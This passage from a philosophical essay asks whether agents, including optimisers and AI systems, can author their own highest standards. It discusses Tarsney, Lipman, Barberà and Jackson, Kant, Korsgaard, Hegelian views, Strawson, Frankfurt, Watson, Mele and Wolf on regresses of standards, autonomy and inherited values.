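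Suppose, though, that she has read excellent arguments against maximising expected choiceworthiness and is nearly certain that it is a mistake. It seems odd to call her irrational for ignoring a rule she has good grounds to reject. Tarsney answers that rationality is about matching her choices to what she thinks matters, such as honesty or the patient's peace of mind, and that being rational is not a further thing that matters in itself. He also points out that any theory of rationality applies to people who doubt it. This second argument is stronger, because even someone who says that people should follow only the rules they accept is proposing a rule for everybody.

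Tarsney compares the principle to the rule of inference that Achilles should not have written down as another premise. He notes that the parallel is incomplete because the tortoise never doubts the rule.

The nurse's calculation used a weight of 10 against the lie and 2 for it, but different moral theories have no common unit, and she may be unsure how to convert between their units. If the weight against lying should be only 2, the calculation favours lying. Tarsney suggests that she treat the two conversions as two versions of the first theory and divide its probability between them. If she finds them equally likely, the average weight against lying is 6, and 0.4 × 6 still exceeds 0.6 × 2, so she should tell the truth. This works only if reasons in all moral theories can be measured on one underlying scale, which Tarsney thinks plausible but does not claim to have established.

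Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds a similar regress for designers of AI systems that make moral decisions. Robinson argues that existing proposals for where to stop the regress are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes a new stopping point.

### Deciding how to decide

People can face a regress even when they know exactly what they want. Someone might have to choose between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Which is worth more depends only on a mathematical fact, but hardly anyone could tell by looking at the number. She could guess, run a test on a computer, or buy a book of algorithms to find a better test. She may be unsure how long the test would take or whether the book is worth its price, so she also has to decide how to make the choice.

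Economists often assume that people pick the best decision procedure, allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, observes that this looks inconsistent, because if people cannot reliably find the best action, it is odd to assume that they find the best procedure. Assuming that they find the best procedure for choosing procedures does not help either.

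Lipman's solution is a fixed point of a different kind, a list of options that already includes every available way of learning more about the options on it, so another level would add nothing. To build one, Lipman starts with the two prizes, adds the ways of investigating them, then the ways of investigating those, and so on. In general, even infinitely many steps are not enough, because a procedure might use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, in which case it belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues into the transfinite, as Trammell later did, and proves that the list eventually stops growing. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal, though the limit can be infinite.

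The chooser does not have to think through the series, because it is the economist's way of fully describing her situation. She takes the option that looks best to her, and "buy the book first" is one of the options. Lipman takes her impressions as given and says they "may be far from correct". No procedure on the list can remove all the uncertainty about itself.

Every level here serves a single end, getting more money, just as the levels of chess strategy that Wiener described all serve a single end. Lipman's result therefore shows how an agent with limited powers can have a complete set of procedures to choose from, but it has no bearing on whether money is worth pursuing.

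### Voting rules that survive their own vote

A group can use its voting rule to decide whether to keep that rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a rule self-stable if its users would not vote to replace it with any other. They compare rules that each set a quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass.

In one of their examples, a ten-member committee chooses a quota before knowing what the proposal will be. Four cautious members each have a 1% chance of favouring whatever change comes up, and six reformers each have a 99% chance. The reformers prefer a quota of 4. If exactly four people favour a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so any given reformer is probably one of them and would want it to pass. If only three favour it, she is slightly more likely to be against it. The same reasoning leads the cautious members to prefer a quota of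 8.

Suppose the committee starts with majority rule, a quota of 6. The six reformers have just enough votes to lower it to 4. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it to 8, and the reformers can't get the eight votes needed to lower it again. The reformers would have done better to keep majority rule, but self-stability is defined without regard to such foresight. Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable in this committee.

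The result depends on who the members are. If they all had the same chance of favouring change, majority rule would be self-stable, but Barberà and Jackson also describe a committee of five in which every quota would lose to another. One remedy is a separate quota for changing the rule. A constitution that decides ordinary business by simple majority and requires unanimity to change that rule is always self-stable.

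California had the opposite arrangement. Until 2000, local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a statewide proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold for school bonds to 55% and passed with 53.4%, below the new threshold.

Testing whether a rule, applied to itself, would be kept may not single out one rule. All three voting rules open to the banker's nine idealised copies pass this test. In the committee of ten, majority rule fails, but two quotas still pass.

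### Where the weights come from

Convergence determines which career follows from a set of weights, but it doesn't supply the weights. The banker's two standards converged on nursing because of the four weights she started with. If standard B had given A only 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two figures for A's weight would have approached one third, and banking would have won.

A defender of the numbered argument can therefore accept all of these results. The final weighting, two thirds for A and one third for B, is new in the sense that neither standard recommended it at the start. But it follows from weights the banker already had, just as the quickest route follows from a map and a measure. The defender can no longer say, however, that a choice between standards is impossible because each choice would need another before it.

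Convergence also doesn't show that the standard it reaches is right. The calculation would have been the same if A had ranked outcomes by number of paperclips and B by number of staples, and a machine with those standards would have ended up giving paperclips two thirds of the weight. Tarsney's principle has a similar limit, since an agent certain that only paperclips matter would satisfy it by making paperclips.

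Barberà and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better. They also cite a theorem by the economist Semih Koray, which shows that if people's preferences can vary widely enough, dictatorships are the only voting rules that would choose themselves whatever those preferences were.

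## Whether a will can give itself its own law

Koray's dictatorships would choose themselves regardless of what most people wanted, but only because one person's wants decide everything. Immanuel Kant thought that every rational will has a law that doesn't depend on anyone's wants and isn't imposed by anyone else. If he was right, the regress of standards ends in a law that is the agent's own. Totschnig follows this tradition when he says that a fully autonomous machine would decide its own goal. But it is hard to see how a will could give itself a law unless it already had a law to follow in doing so.

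### The law of a free will

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant started from what ordinary people think about duty. As Schaab explains in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, Kant compared two people who help someone in distress. One helps because the sight of suffering pains him, while the other feels no sympathy and helps because it is his duty. Both aim to relieve suffering, but Kant found moral worth only in the second, so the difference had to lie in their maxims, the principles on which they act. The dutiful helper chooses his maxim because it is fit to be a law for everyone. This leads to the categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on maxims that we could also will to be universal laws.

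Suppose the banker, now a nurse, wants a day off and considers telling the ward that she is ill. Her maxim is to say she is ill whenever she would rather stay at home. If everybody did that, ward managers would stop believing such calls, and hers would fail. She cannot will both that everyone act on the maxim and that it get her the day off, so she may not act on it. The test depends only on whether her maxim could be a law, not on any ranking by health, happiness or money.

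Kant defined autonomy as "the characteristic of the will by which it is a law to itself". A will is heteronomous if it takes its law from elsewhere, such as from God or custom. Kant counted a person's own desires as an outside source too, because a rule that serves a desire binds only people who have that desire. He also argued that a free will must have a law, because a will is a kind of cause and causes operate by laws. The will cannot get this law from outside and remain free. Since nothing outside the will can settle what the law commands, the only requirement is that it have the form of a law, which is what the categorical imperative demands. If this is right, premise 3 of the numbered argument is false of rational wills, since they have a reason that does not come from any objective they pursue.

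### Reasons for the first law

Terry Pinkard, a scholar of Hegel, finds a paradox in the idea of a will giving itself its own law, as Kleingeld and Willaschek recount in *Autonomy Without Paradox* (2019). A will that imposes a law on itself either has a reason to choose that law or has none. If it has a reason, that reason was already binding before the will gave itself any law, so the will did not author its most basic norm. If it has no reason, the choice is arbitrary. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, adds that the problem arises even before the will considers which law to choose, because if all reasons come from self-legislation, a will that has not yet legislated has no reason to begin.

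*Pinkard on German Idealism* (Stern, 2004) quotes Robert Pippin making a similar point. He finds it hard to imagine someone under no law writing one and then submitting to it, unless some law already required her to submit. This is the regress of standards, with laws in place of measures. A will that escaped the regress by choosing for no reason would be like the planner with the electrical fault.

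A second worry is that whoever makes a law can repeal it. Suppose the nurse promises a colleague to cover a night shift and also resolves to go running every morning. Only the colleague can release her from the promise, but she can drop the resolution whenever she likes. A law she gives herself looks more like the resolution. Kant raised this difficulty himself in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), noting that someone who imposes an obligation on himself could always release himself from it.

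Søren Kierkegaard thought that a self-given law was about as strict as the blows Sancho Panza gives his own backside. He also compared a person who claims to be his own absolute master to a king without a country, against whom rebellion is legitimate at any moment. In the twentieth century, Elizabeth Anscombe called the idea of legislating for oneself absurd, because a legislator must have superior power over those who are to obey. She suggested that we might as well call every decision a vote that always produces a majority of one to nil.

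Kant answered the worry about repeal by distinguishing two aspects of a person. According to Schaab, the self that legislates is probably the one that has pure practical reason, which all rational beings share, and the self that obeys is the particular human being with her desires. The nurse cannot repeal the law, because reason could not have decided otherwise. But then the legislator is the same in her as in everyone else, and nothing about the law is up to her. Kant also distinguished the author of a law's content from whoever makes the law binding, and he seems to have held that the moral law's content has no author. These distinctions make the law harder to escape, but less literally something she gives herself.

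### A law that nobody gave

Kleingeld and Willaschek think that interpreters created the paradox by misreading Kant. They distinguish the Moral Law, the single highest principle that the categorical imperative expresses, from the many moral laws that result from applying it, such as the law against lying. In their view, Kant never clearly says that we legislate the Moral Law. He says that we should regard ourselves as legislating particular laws through our maxims. The *Groundwork* uses the noun "autonomy" 25 times and "self-legislating" only once, in a sentence about how we must *view* the will. On this reading, autonomy is part of a thought experiment in which the nurse asks what would follow if her maxim became a law for everyone, herself included. She does not enact a law that she could later repeal.

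Kleingeld and Willaschek propose that the Moral Law is a basic principle of practical reason, and so comes neither from the will nor from an outside authority. Interpreters had assumed that it must come from one or the other. Similarly, nobody enacted the principle that a statement and its denial are never both true, yet people who reason by it are not obeying an outside authority.

One passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* is awkward for this reading, because Kant writes there that pure reason gives the human being a universal law. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that the giver is pure reason and the recipient is a creature with desires as well as reason, so neither gives a law to itself. Schaab regards the question as open. Whatever Kant meant, the proposal removes the paradox by removing the first act of lawgiving, but it does not justify the Moral Law. Kant thought that a justification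 was neither possible nor needed, since people become aware of the law's authority as soon as they form maxims. Someone who forms maxims without noticing that authority will still want a justification.

On this reading, the nurse is autonomous although she did not write the test by which she judges her maxims. Authority, in the sense of having reason to answer to a standard that is rightly one's own, therefore does not require writing the highest standard oneself. Gershman's agent is similar, since it picks its own goals by a rule it did not choose. If the agent lacks autonomy, the reason would have to be that expected surprise, unlike the Moral Law, has no claim to be a principle of reason, and not merely that the agent's highest rule is fixed.

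### Korsgaard's regress argument

Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts has already accepted the law. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Her answer will appeal to a principle, and she can then ask why she adopted that principle. To end the series, she needs a principle about which the question makes no sense. Korsgaard proposes the categorical imperative, which she reads as requiring only that a free will choose a law, and a free will does that anyway.

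Korsgaard admits that this does not yet establish morality, since someone who acts on every passing desire also has a law, and so does an egoist. In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Kahn (2017) argues that the principle does not tell anyone what to do. If free agents conform to it whatever they do, it is empty, and if unfree agents can never conform to it, they can hardly be at fault for failing.

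In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard therefore adds an argument about practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a nurse or somebody's friend. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, reconstructs it in steps like these:

1. To act, you must take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can do this only if acting on the impulse fits a practical identity of yours.
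3. You can ask why you should keep that identity, and any other particular identity you appeal to will raise the same question.
4. The series ends only with your identity as a human being, meaning a reflective creature that needs reasons in order to act.
5. That identity can give you reasons only if you value it.
6. So if you act at all, you must value your own humanity.

Suppose a nurse wants to stay after her shift with a frightened patient. Being a nurse makes that desire a reason for her to stay. If someone asks why she should remain a nurse, she cannot answer that nurses comfort frightened patients, because on Korsgaard's view that is a reason only for someone who already identifies as a nurse. She might say that she is also a Christian or a mother, but the same question applies to those identities. In the end, she can say that she would have no reasons without some identity, and that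 a human being cannot live without reasons. If she accepts this answer, she is treating her humanity as something that matters.

The argument so far concerns only the agent's own humanity. To extend it to other people's, Korsgaard argues that reasons cannot be private, much as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a language cannot be. John Skorupski replies that other people can understand an egoist's reasons without sharing them. Many critics reject this final stage even if they find the earlier ones promising.

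Stern doubts step 3. He imagines someone urging a loving son to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time on visits to his sick mother. The son knows that a different upbringing might have made him a different man. But the case for trading would persuade only someone who had already stopped being a loving son, so he has no reason to doubt that identity, and no regress begins. Stern prefers a second version of the argument, which does not require such doubts. In this version, a particular identity is valuable only because it gives a person reasons and values to live by. Anyone who thinks so must value leading a life with reasons in it, and must therefore value herself as a rational agent.

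Stern thinks this version can succeed on Korsgaard's own terms, which include her claim that nothing is valuable independently of us. The son could still object that he visits his mother because she matters, not because visiting her gives him something to live by. Korsgaard has to rule out this objection beforehand, so her argument depends heavily on her case against realism.

### What we must think and whether it is true

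Even if every agent must think that her humanity is valuable, it may not be. Barry Stroud raised a general form of this objection in 1968, arguing that any proof that something must be true can be weakened into a proof that we must believe it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument works from the agent's own point of view. She compares value to colour, since we would not find the colours someone sees by opening his skull. "If you think reasons and values are unreal, go and make a choice", she writes, and you will change your mind. Allan Gibbard defends her here. He thinks that asking whether humanity is valuable is the same as asking whether to value it, and that we have no other way to approach the question.

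This is a good reply to someone who demands proof that does not depend on any point of view, but it is weaker against someone who asks whether our point of view is a good one. The route planner cannot rank routes without treating fewer minutes as better, but that does not make minutes worth saving. Korsgaard can say that the nurse, unlike the planner, asks whether minutes matter and finds that she cannot go on without an answer, but needing an answer does not guarantee that the answer is true.

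Paul Guyer asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, describes the choice this leaves Korsgaard. If she answers that agency or rationality is objectively valuable, she assumes the kind of value her argument was meant to explain. If she gives some other reason, Guyer can ask why anyone should care about that too.

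Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) suggests an answer, which Schaab illustrates with her example of building a house. Someone who makes no attempt to put up a shelter is not building a house at all, even badly. Similarly, the principles of practical reason are supposed to be constitutive of action, so that anyone who acts is at least trying to follow them. A builder who dislikes the standards of house-building can take up sculpture instead, but nobody can take up something else instead of acting, because even deciding to do so would be an action. This explains why Guyer's question never comes up as a real choice between two ways of living. It does not show that being an agent is good, as someone who hated having to choose might point out. Korsgaard concedes that her argument cannot stop a person who is willing to give up agency altogether.

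Another gap lies between valuing things and being valuable. Andrea Sangiovanni grants that to value something may be to endorse it on reflection, but denies that we must therefore think our power of endorsement valuable. As Erkan remarks, a painter who makes a canvas blue need not be blue. Rae Langton finds it paradoxical that human beings should have value in themselves only because they confer it on themselves. Erkan considers a severely depressed woman who values nothing, including herself. If all value comes from valuing, nothing has value for her, and in a society of only such people, nothing would have value at all. Following Langton, Erkan proposes that a value could be both conferred and intrinsic if the relation that confers it lies inside the person. This explains how value could be both, but it does not account for the value of the depressed woman, who confers none. In her later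 essay *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard writes that we *express* the value we place on ourselves when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely. This sounds less like creating value, though it still describes an attitude of ours.

Kahn examines an earlier regress argument of Korsgaard's, which traces the goodness of things back through their conditions. A pizza is good if someone wants it, satisfying the want is good if it contributes to her happiness, and her happiness is good if she has a morally good will. Korsgaard concludes that rational choice is the source of this goodness. Kahn answers that only choosing *correctly* could be the source, and that the argument leaves open what makes a choice correct. A religious believer could accept every step and hold that a good will is one that obeys God. One could even hold that a good will is one that obeys Emma Woodhouse, as Harriet Smith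 does in Jane Austen's *Emma*, although Korsgaard herself uses Harriet as an example of someone who lacks autonomy.

Stern notices a similar problem in a simple form of the argument, which says that people must value their own nature because their needs make things good for them. Satan could use the same reasoning to conclude that devilishness is valuable. In the version Stern prefers, Satan must value only his rational agency, so he avoids that conclusion but can still use his agency for devilish purposes. The argument would give him reason to stop only with the disputed step from valuing his own humanity, or his own reason, to valuing other people's.

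O'Shea objects that the argument does not settle which identity to adopt. If the banker must have some identity, she can meet that requirement by staying at the bank. Morality may exclude a life of fraud, but it permits both banking and nursing, and beyond that Korsgaard offers little to guide the choice except consistency and the agent's own endorsement. Sharon Street, who defends a view that O'Shea calls Humean constructivism, accepts this. She thinks an agent's reasons come from the agent's own judgments, and that the only general constraint is that those judgments fit together. An agent cannot, for instance, require herself always to maximise profit and also never to profit from unsafe working conditions. Like subjectivism, Street's view implies that a reflective paperclip maker could have full authority over itself.

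What Korsgaard's argument implies for authority is less dramatic than her language of lawgiving suggests. If it succeeds, the nurse endorses particular identities, and in that sense they are her own work. She does not choose to be a creature that needs reasons, and she does not decide that such a creature must value itself. She discovers both by reflecting on what she was already doing. Her highest standard is authoritative because she cannot act without it, not because she wrote it. (Agnes Callard has a further objection to self-endorsement, which concerns people who are still acquiring a value.)

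### Lawgiving without a first lawgiver

Both the paradox and Korsgaard's solution involve only one person and her own will. Pinkard finds an alternative in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where a master imposes norms on a vassal. This arrangement is unstable because recognition is not mutual. In the passage Stern quotes, Pinkard suggests that the two could resolve this by imposing norms on each other, so that each is both a lawgiver and subject to law.

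Khurana (2013), in *Paradoxes of Autonomy*, recommends giving up the legal model and thinking of autonomy as participation in a practice. When a student nurse arrives on the ward, for example, older nurses correct the way she washes her hands and tell her what she may not repeat to visitors. She learns what the rules are for, begins to correct others, and may eventually argue that one of the rules should go. By then the norms are hers, though she never had to make or choose them from a position outside all norms. Neither did anyone else, since the nurses who trained her had learned in the same way.

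This deals well with the worry about repeal. She cannot release herself from the rules at will, because her colleagues can hold her to them, as the colleague could hold her to the promise about the night shift. It also meets much of Anscombe's objection, because she is not the only one who applies the law to her. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. Members of a feuding clan may hold one another to a code of revenge, recognise each other as equals under it and grow up with it without having chosen it. The clan then differs from the nurses only in that its practice is bad. It is also unclear how two people with no norms could begin to bind each other, since each would be performing the same kind of arbitrary act that failed when one person tried it alone.

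Stern's own reading of Hegel offers a way to criticise the clan. On this reading, what is right is whatever realising freedom requires, and a practice that traps its members in vendettas would fail that test. But the test's authority does not come from the clan's agreement. John McDowell, whom Stern also quotes, gives up the idea of a first act. He thinks it "makes no sense" to picture an act that creates norms where there were none, because we are always already subject to some. Our freedom to legislate has to include some receptivity. Khurana agrees that freedom and law depend on each other, but thinks a tension between them remains however one describes the practice.

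If the Hegelians are right, an agent who cannot set her highest standard alone is no more defective than one who cannot invent her own language. On their view, she needs to belong to a community whose members are accountable to one another. Wiener's Greek slave, however clever, did not have this relationship with his master.

### Making a law one's own

Realists such as Charles Larmore and Donald Regan take the paradox as evidence that reasons must be discovered rather than made. In their view, a will that chooses well responds to something, perhaps knowledge, that was already worth choosing. They accept the first half of the dilemma, that a prior norm guides the will, and see nothing wrong with it.

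Korsgaard objects that realists end the regress by simply declaring that some things are reasons, and that they leave it unclear why those reasons should move anybody. The first objection applies to nearly everyone in the debate. Kant, as Kleingeld and Willaschek read him, stops at a principle with no further ground, and O'Shea argues that Korsgaard cannot meet her own demand for an answer that leaves no room to ask why again. The second objection is more serious, because a person can know that a rule is right and still experience it as an order from outside.

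O'Shea replies with an older idea of self-legislation from Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of the generation before Kant. Wolff thought that nature itself obliges us to make ourselves and others more perfect, and that a reasonable man needs no further law because reason makes him a law to himself. He understands why the law of nature holds, though he does not write it, so he needs neither threats nor rewards to follow it. O'Shea adds that understanding may not be enough, since someone who resents a rule she knows to be right is still at odds with herself. The rule also has to become part of her character and feelings.

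Suppose two nurses check every dose twice. One does it because the hospital dismisses nurses who do not. The other does it because she has seen what an overdose does to a child. Neither wrote the rule, but only the second would keep following it if the hospital dropped the requirement. On O'Shea's account, the rule is the second nurse's own, wherever she got it, because she understands the reasons for it and acts on them.

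This answer works only if there are reasons to grasp, and the realist still has to explain how anyone can tell when she has grasped them. If there are such reasons, though, a standard can have authority for an agent even if somebody else supplied it. The numbered argument would then be right that an optimiser cannot create its own highest standard, but this would not be a defect, because nobody else creates theirs either. The planner's problem would be that it grasps no reason for counting minutes, which leaves it worse off than even the first nurse.

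## Whether humans who inherit their standards face the same limit

The nurse who checks every dose because she has seen what an overdose does to a child understands a reason that the route planner cannot. But the sight would not have moved her if she had not already cared about children, and she never chose to care. Natural selection favoured parents who protected their young, her parents taught her to be gentle, and she learned in a hospital how to act on that concern. If the planner cannot create its own objective because it has to start from one that somebody else supplied, it is hard to see how she could create her own values.

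### The parity claim as an argument

One can argue for the parity claim in four steps:

1. A person's first standards come from evolution, upbringing and culture, and she did not choose them.
2. Whenever she adopts or revises a standard for a reason, she relies on standards she already holds.
3. So every standard she ever adopts for a reason depends, directly or through earlier revisions, on standards she did not choose.
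4. An optimiser fails to author its objective because every measure it adopts for a reason depends in this way on a measure it did not choose.

Therefore, if the optimiser is not the author of its objective, she is not the author of her values.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Step 3 follows from the first two, because the nurse's first revision can draw only on what she was given, and her second only on that and the result of the first. A realist about value might dispute step 2 and say that she responds to the badness of the child's suffering, not to a standard of her own. But she did not choose the sensitivity that lets her notice that badness, so she still depends on her upbringing.

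Step 4 leaves out part of the original argument against optimisers, which was that any measure they select remains a means to the old one. A standard can depend on an earlier one without serving it. Schmidtz's Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, and later operated on patients for their own sake. But this doesn't separate humans from machines, since the planner that switched to safety also stopped serving travel time. Humans and optimisers clearly both start from something unchosen, but the parity claim depends on the further assumption that such a start rules out authorship.

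### A regress of principles of choice

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argued that a start of this kind rules out moral responsibility. His argument, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of how you are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
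3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. You can make such a choice for reasons only if you already have some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, you must also be responsible for having P1, so you must have chosen P1.
6. You could have chosen P1 only by some earlier principles, P2, and so on.
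7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose the banker made herself compassionate by volunteering at a hospice, and someone praises her for it. On Strawson's argument, she deserves ultimate credit only if she is also responsible for the dissatisfaction that made her try and the persistence that made her succeed. If she got her persistence from her father, she cannot take ultimate credit for it. If she trained herself to persist when she was twenty, she would also have to be responsible for whatever made her do that. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but not in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the outcome.

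Chance does not remove this limit. The philosopher Robert Kane proposed that when people struggle between duty and desire, their efforts of will are partly undetermined, and that people make themselves through such struggles. Strawson replies that if chance determines whether the effort succeeds, the person who succeeds is merely lucky. A self that stands apart from a person's character and decides whether to follow it would not remove the limit either, because its decisions would also depend on how it is.

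Strawson quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, who in 1886 called the idea of a thing that causes itself "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". Nietzsche compared people who want ultimate responsibility for their actions to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

By true responsibility, Strawson means a kind that, if people had it, would mean it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, reject step 2. In their view, a person is responsible as long as nothing like a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command made her act, however she came to be the person she is. Strawson answers that this kind of responsibility could never make hell just. Many compatibilists agree, and conclude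 that the stronger kind is not worth discussing because nobody could have it. Strawson replies that the stronger kind is what most people mean by moral responsibility.

Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that ordinary opinion supports step 2 so clearly. He imagines two citizens who pass a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help. The other had a bad one and walks on, though he would have helped if he had been raised like the first. Most of us praise the first man more, even though luck made the difference. We also tend to think that people deserve credit only for what they control, which would make the two men equally deserving. Since common sense supports both judgments, Hartman argues, it cannot by itself establish step 2. He also suspects that people find the step plausible because they generalise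 from upbringings that obviously damage responsibility to all upbringings.

The same choice arises for authorship. One could insist that to author a value, a person must have authored the values by which she chose it. Strawson's regress then shows that nobody authors anything, and the parity claim is true. But we don't normally use the word so strictly. A novelist is the author of her book although she invented neither English nor the novel, and although her taste in plots came from books that her mother read to her. If only the strict sense counts, the planner lacks something that nobody could have. In the ordinary sense, some people are authors of what they do and others are not, and the parity claim is false if the banker meets the ordinary test and no optimiser can. (Agnes Callard answers Strawson by describing people who make themselves by working towards values they do not yet fully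 hold.)

### Desires about desires

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed a test of whether a desire is a person's own that does not depend on where the desire came from. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving, both of whom always give in. One hates his craving and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean. The other has no preference about which desire moves him. Frankfurt called a desire to be moved by a certain desire a second-order volition, and someone who has none a wanton. The unwilling addict makes the desire to stay clean more truly his own by siding with it, so the craving moves him against his will.

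On this account, the banker's tenderness towards patients is her own if she wants it to guide what she does, even though she learned it from her parents.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why people should care about their second-order volitions. These are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires, without giving any of them special authority. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, with no preference about which of them prevails, and the same could happen at the third level. Gershman's goal-choosing agent illustrates the problem. It uses one measure to decide which goals will move it, so it has something like Frankfurt's two levels, but few people would say this alone makes its goals its own.

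Frankfurt foresaw a regress and thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. When she commits herself decisively to a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no question about them remains to be asked. Watson objects that simply refusing to go higher is arbitrary. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes higher-order desires unnecessary. Piper similarly argues in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that nobody can settle whether a question remains just by deciding that none does. Someone who is too tired to examine her desires further does not give authority to the last one she reached by stopping there. Frankfurt later appealed instead to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness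 or resistance. This ends the regress more naturally, because being satisfied is not a further act that needs approval, but a person may also feel no resistance because somebody has trained it out of her.

For Watson, the important distinction is between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no value at all in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. He thinks she acts freely when these values determine what she does.

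This account distinguishes inherited attitudes that a person's judgment still supports from those it no longer does. A man raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson classes his aversion with hunger and anger, as something that moves him independently of his judgment. If the man still thought that marriage vows mattered, the same childhood lesson would be one of his values.

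The parity argument also applies to the judgment, because the man learned from someone what a good marriage is. Watson accepts something very close to the argument's second step. He writes that a person can reject one set of ends only from the standpoint of another, and that if she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent. He presents this as a fact about having values, not as a limit on authorship.

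It is less clear that judgments have the special authority he denies to second-order desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give her child up for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing so. Some philosophers think she could keep the child without betraying anything very deep about herself. If they are right, a person can be estranged even from her considered judgment.

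### Ordinary upbringings and implanted values

Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts are structural, since they make ownership depend on how a person's attitudes fit together now. On historical accounts, ownership also depends on how she came to have them. Alfred Mele gives an example of why this might matter. Ann is a philosopher who has devoted herself to her work for years. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, and her dean secretly has her brainwashed until her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. On a structural account, Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's are, but most people would say that Beth's devotion to work is not her own, or at least not yet.

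Mele's explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. John Christman instead asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had been paying attention to it, provided that she could reflect on it and was not deceiving herself. Beth would presumably have resisted. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's answer to the regress of desires structural and those of Christman and Mele procedural. On the procedural accounts, an attitude gets its authority from the way a person formed it, so she does not need a higher desire to give it that authority.

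Historical accounts handle Beth's case well but have more trouble with an ordinary childhood. A three-year-old whose father teaches her to share her toys cannot assess his methods. We could ask whether the adult she became would have resisted them, but those methods partly shaped that adult's outlook. A woman whose parents taught her always to defer to men might approve of that teaching for the same reason. Christman would not count her approval if the teaching had damaged her ability to reflect. But then we need to know which kinds of teaching do that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to distinguish them without already assuming an idea of self-government.

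The line plausibly depends on whether the teaching leaves the child able to question it. Her father's lesson about sharing passes this test, because at fifteen she can ask whether she should lend her sister everything she owns. Indoctrination that makes every doubt unthinkable fails it. The test explains how inherited values can become a person's own without her having chosen them. It also weakens the contrast between humans and machines, because the source of the first values does not matter as long as the system can later examine them. Mele's idea of bypassing has a similar consequence, since nobody can bypass capacities that do not exist yet, and so giving a child or a machine its first values bypasses nothing.

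### Being able to see what is good

The philosopher Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, thinks that the demand for self-creation rests on a misunderstanding. Her example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up adoring his father and imprisons and tortures people on a whim. JoJo acts on his own desires and approves of them on reflection, so on a structural account he is fully responsible. Wolf disagrees because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. He lacks what she calls sanity, the ability to understand the world and recognise what is good and bad in it. Her objection is not that JoJo did not create himself, since nobody does, but a sane person can notice her faults and correct them.

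| Account | The banker's ordinary upbringing | Kindness implanted overnight | JoJo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present structure | Her own, if she endorses it | Her own, if she endorses it | His own |
| History | Her own, if she was able to question it | Not her own | Probably not his own |
| Ability to recognise good reasons | Responsible | Responsible, if she can see why kindness is good | Not responsible |

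The last row concerns responsibility, the subject of Wolf's account. It shows that an upbringing that blinds someone to what matters threatens her responsibility, but one that teaches her to see it does not, however thorough it was.

Wolf relied on readers to share her reaction to JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on what people think of him do not seem to support her. This removes some of the evidence for her view but does not refute it, since ordinary reactions may be too harsh. Authorship may also differ from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Othello is the author of Desdemona's murder although he is badly wrong about his reasons for it, and argues that he might still be its author even if jealousy had made him incapable of seeing the truth. JoJo's cruelty could be his own in the same way.

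Wolf's account also holds only if there is something for a sane person to recognise. If there is, the parity claim fails for the planner, because the banker can recognise that a quiet street is worth sparing and the planner cannot. But the planner's problem would then be a lack of understanding, and Wolf's argument does not imply that a machine given its first values by its designers could never have that understanding.

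### Denials that people work to a fixed criterion

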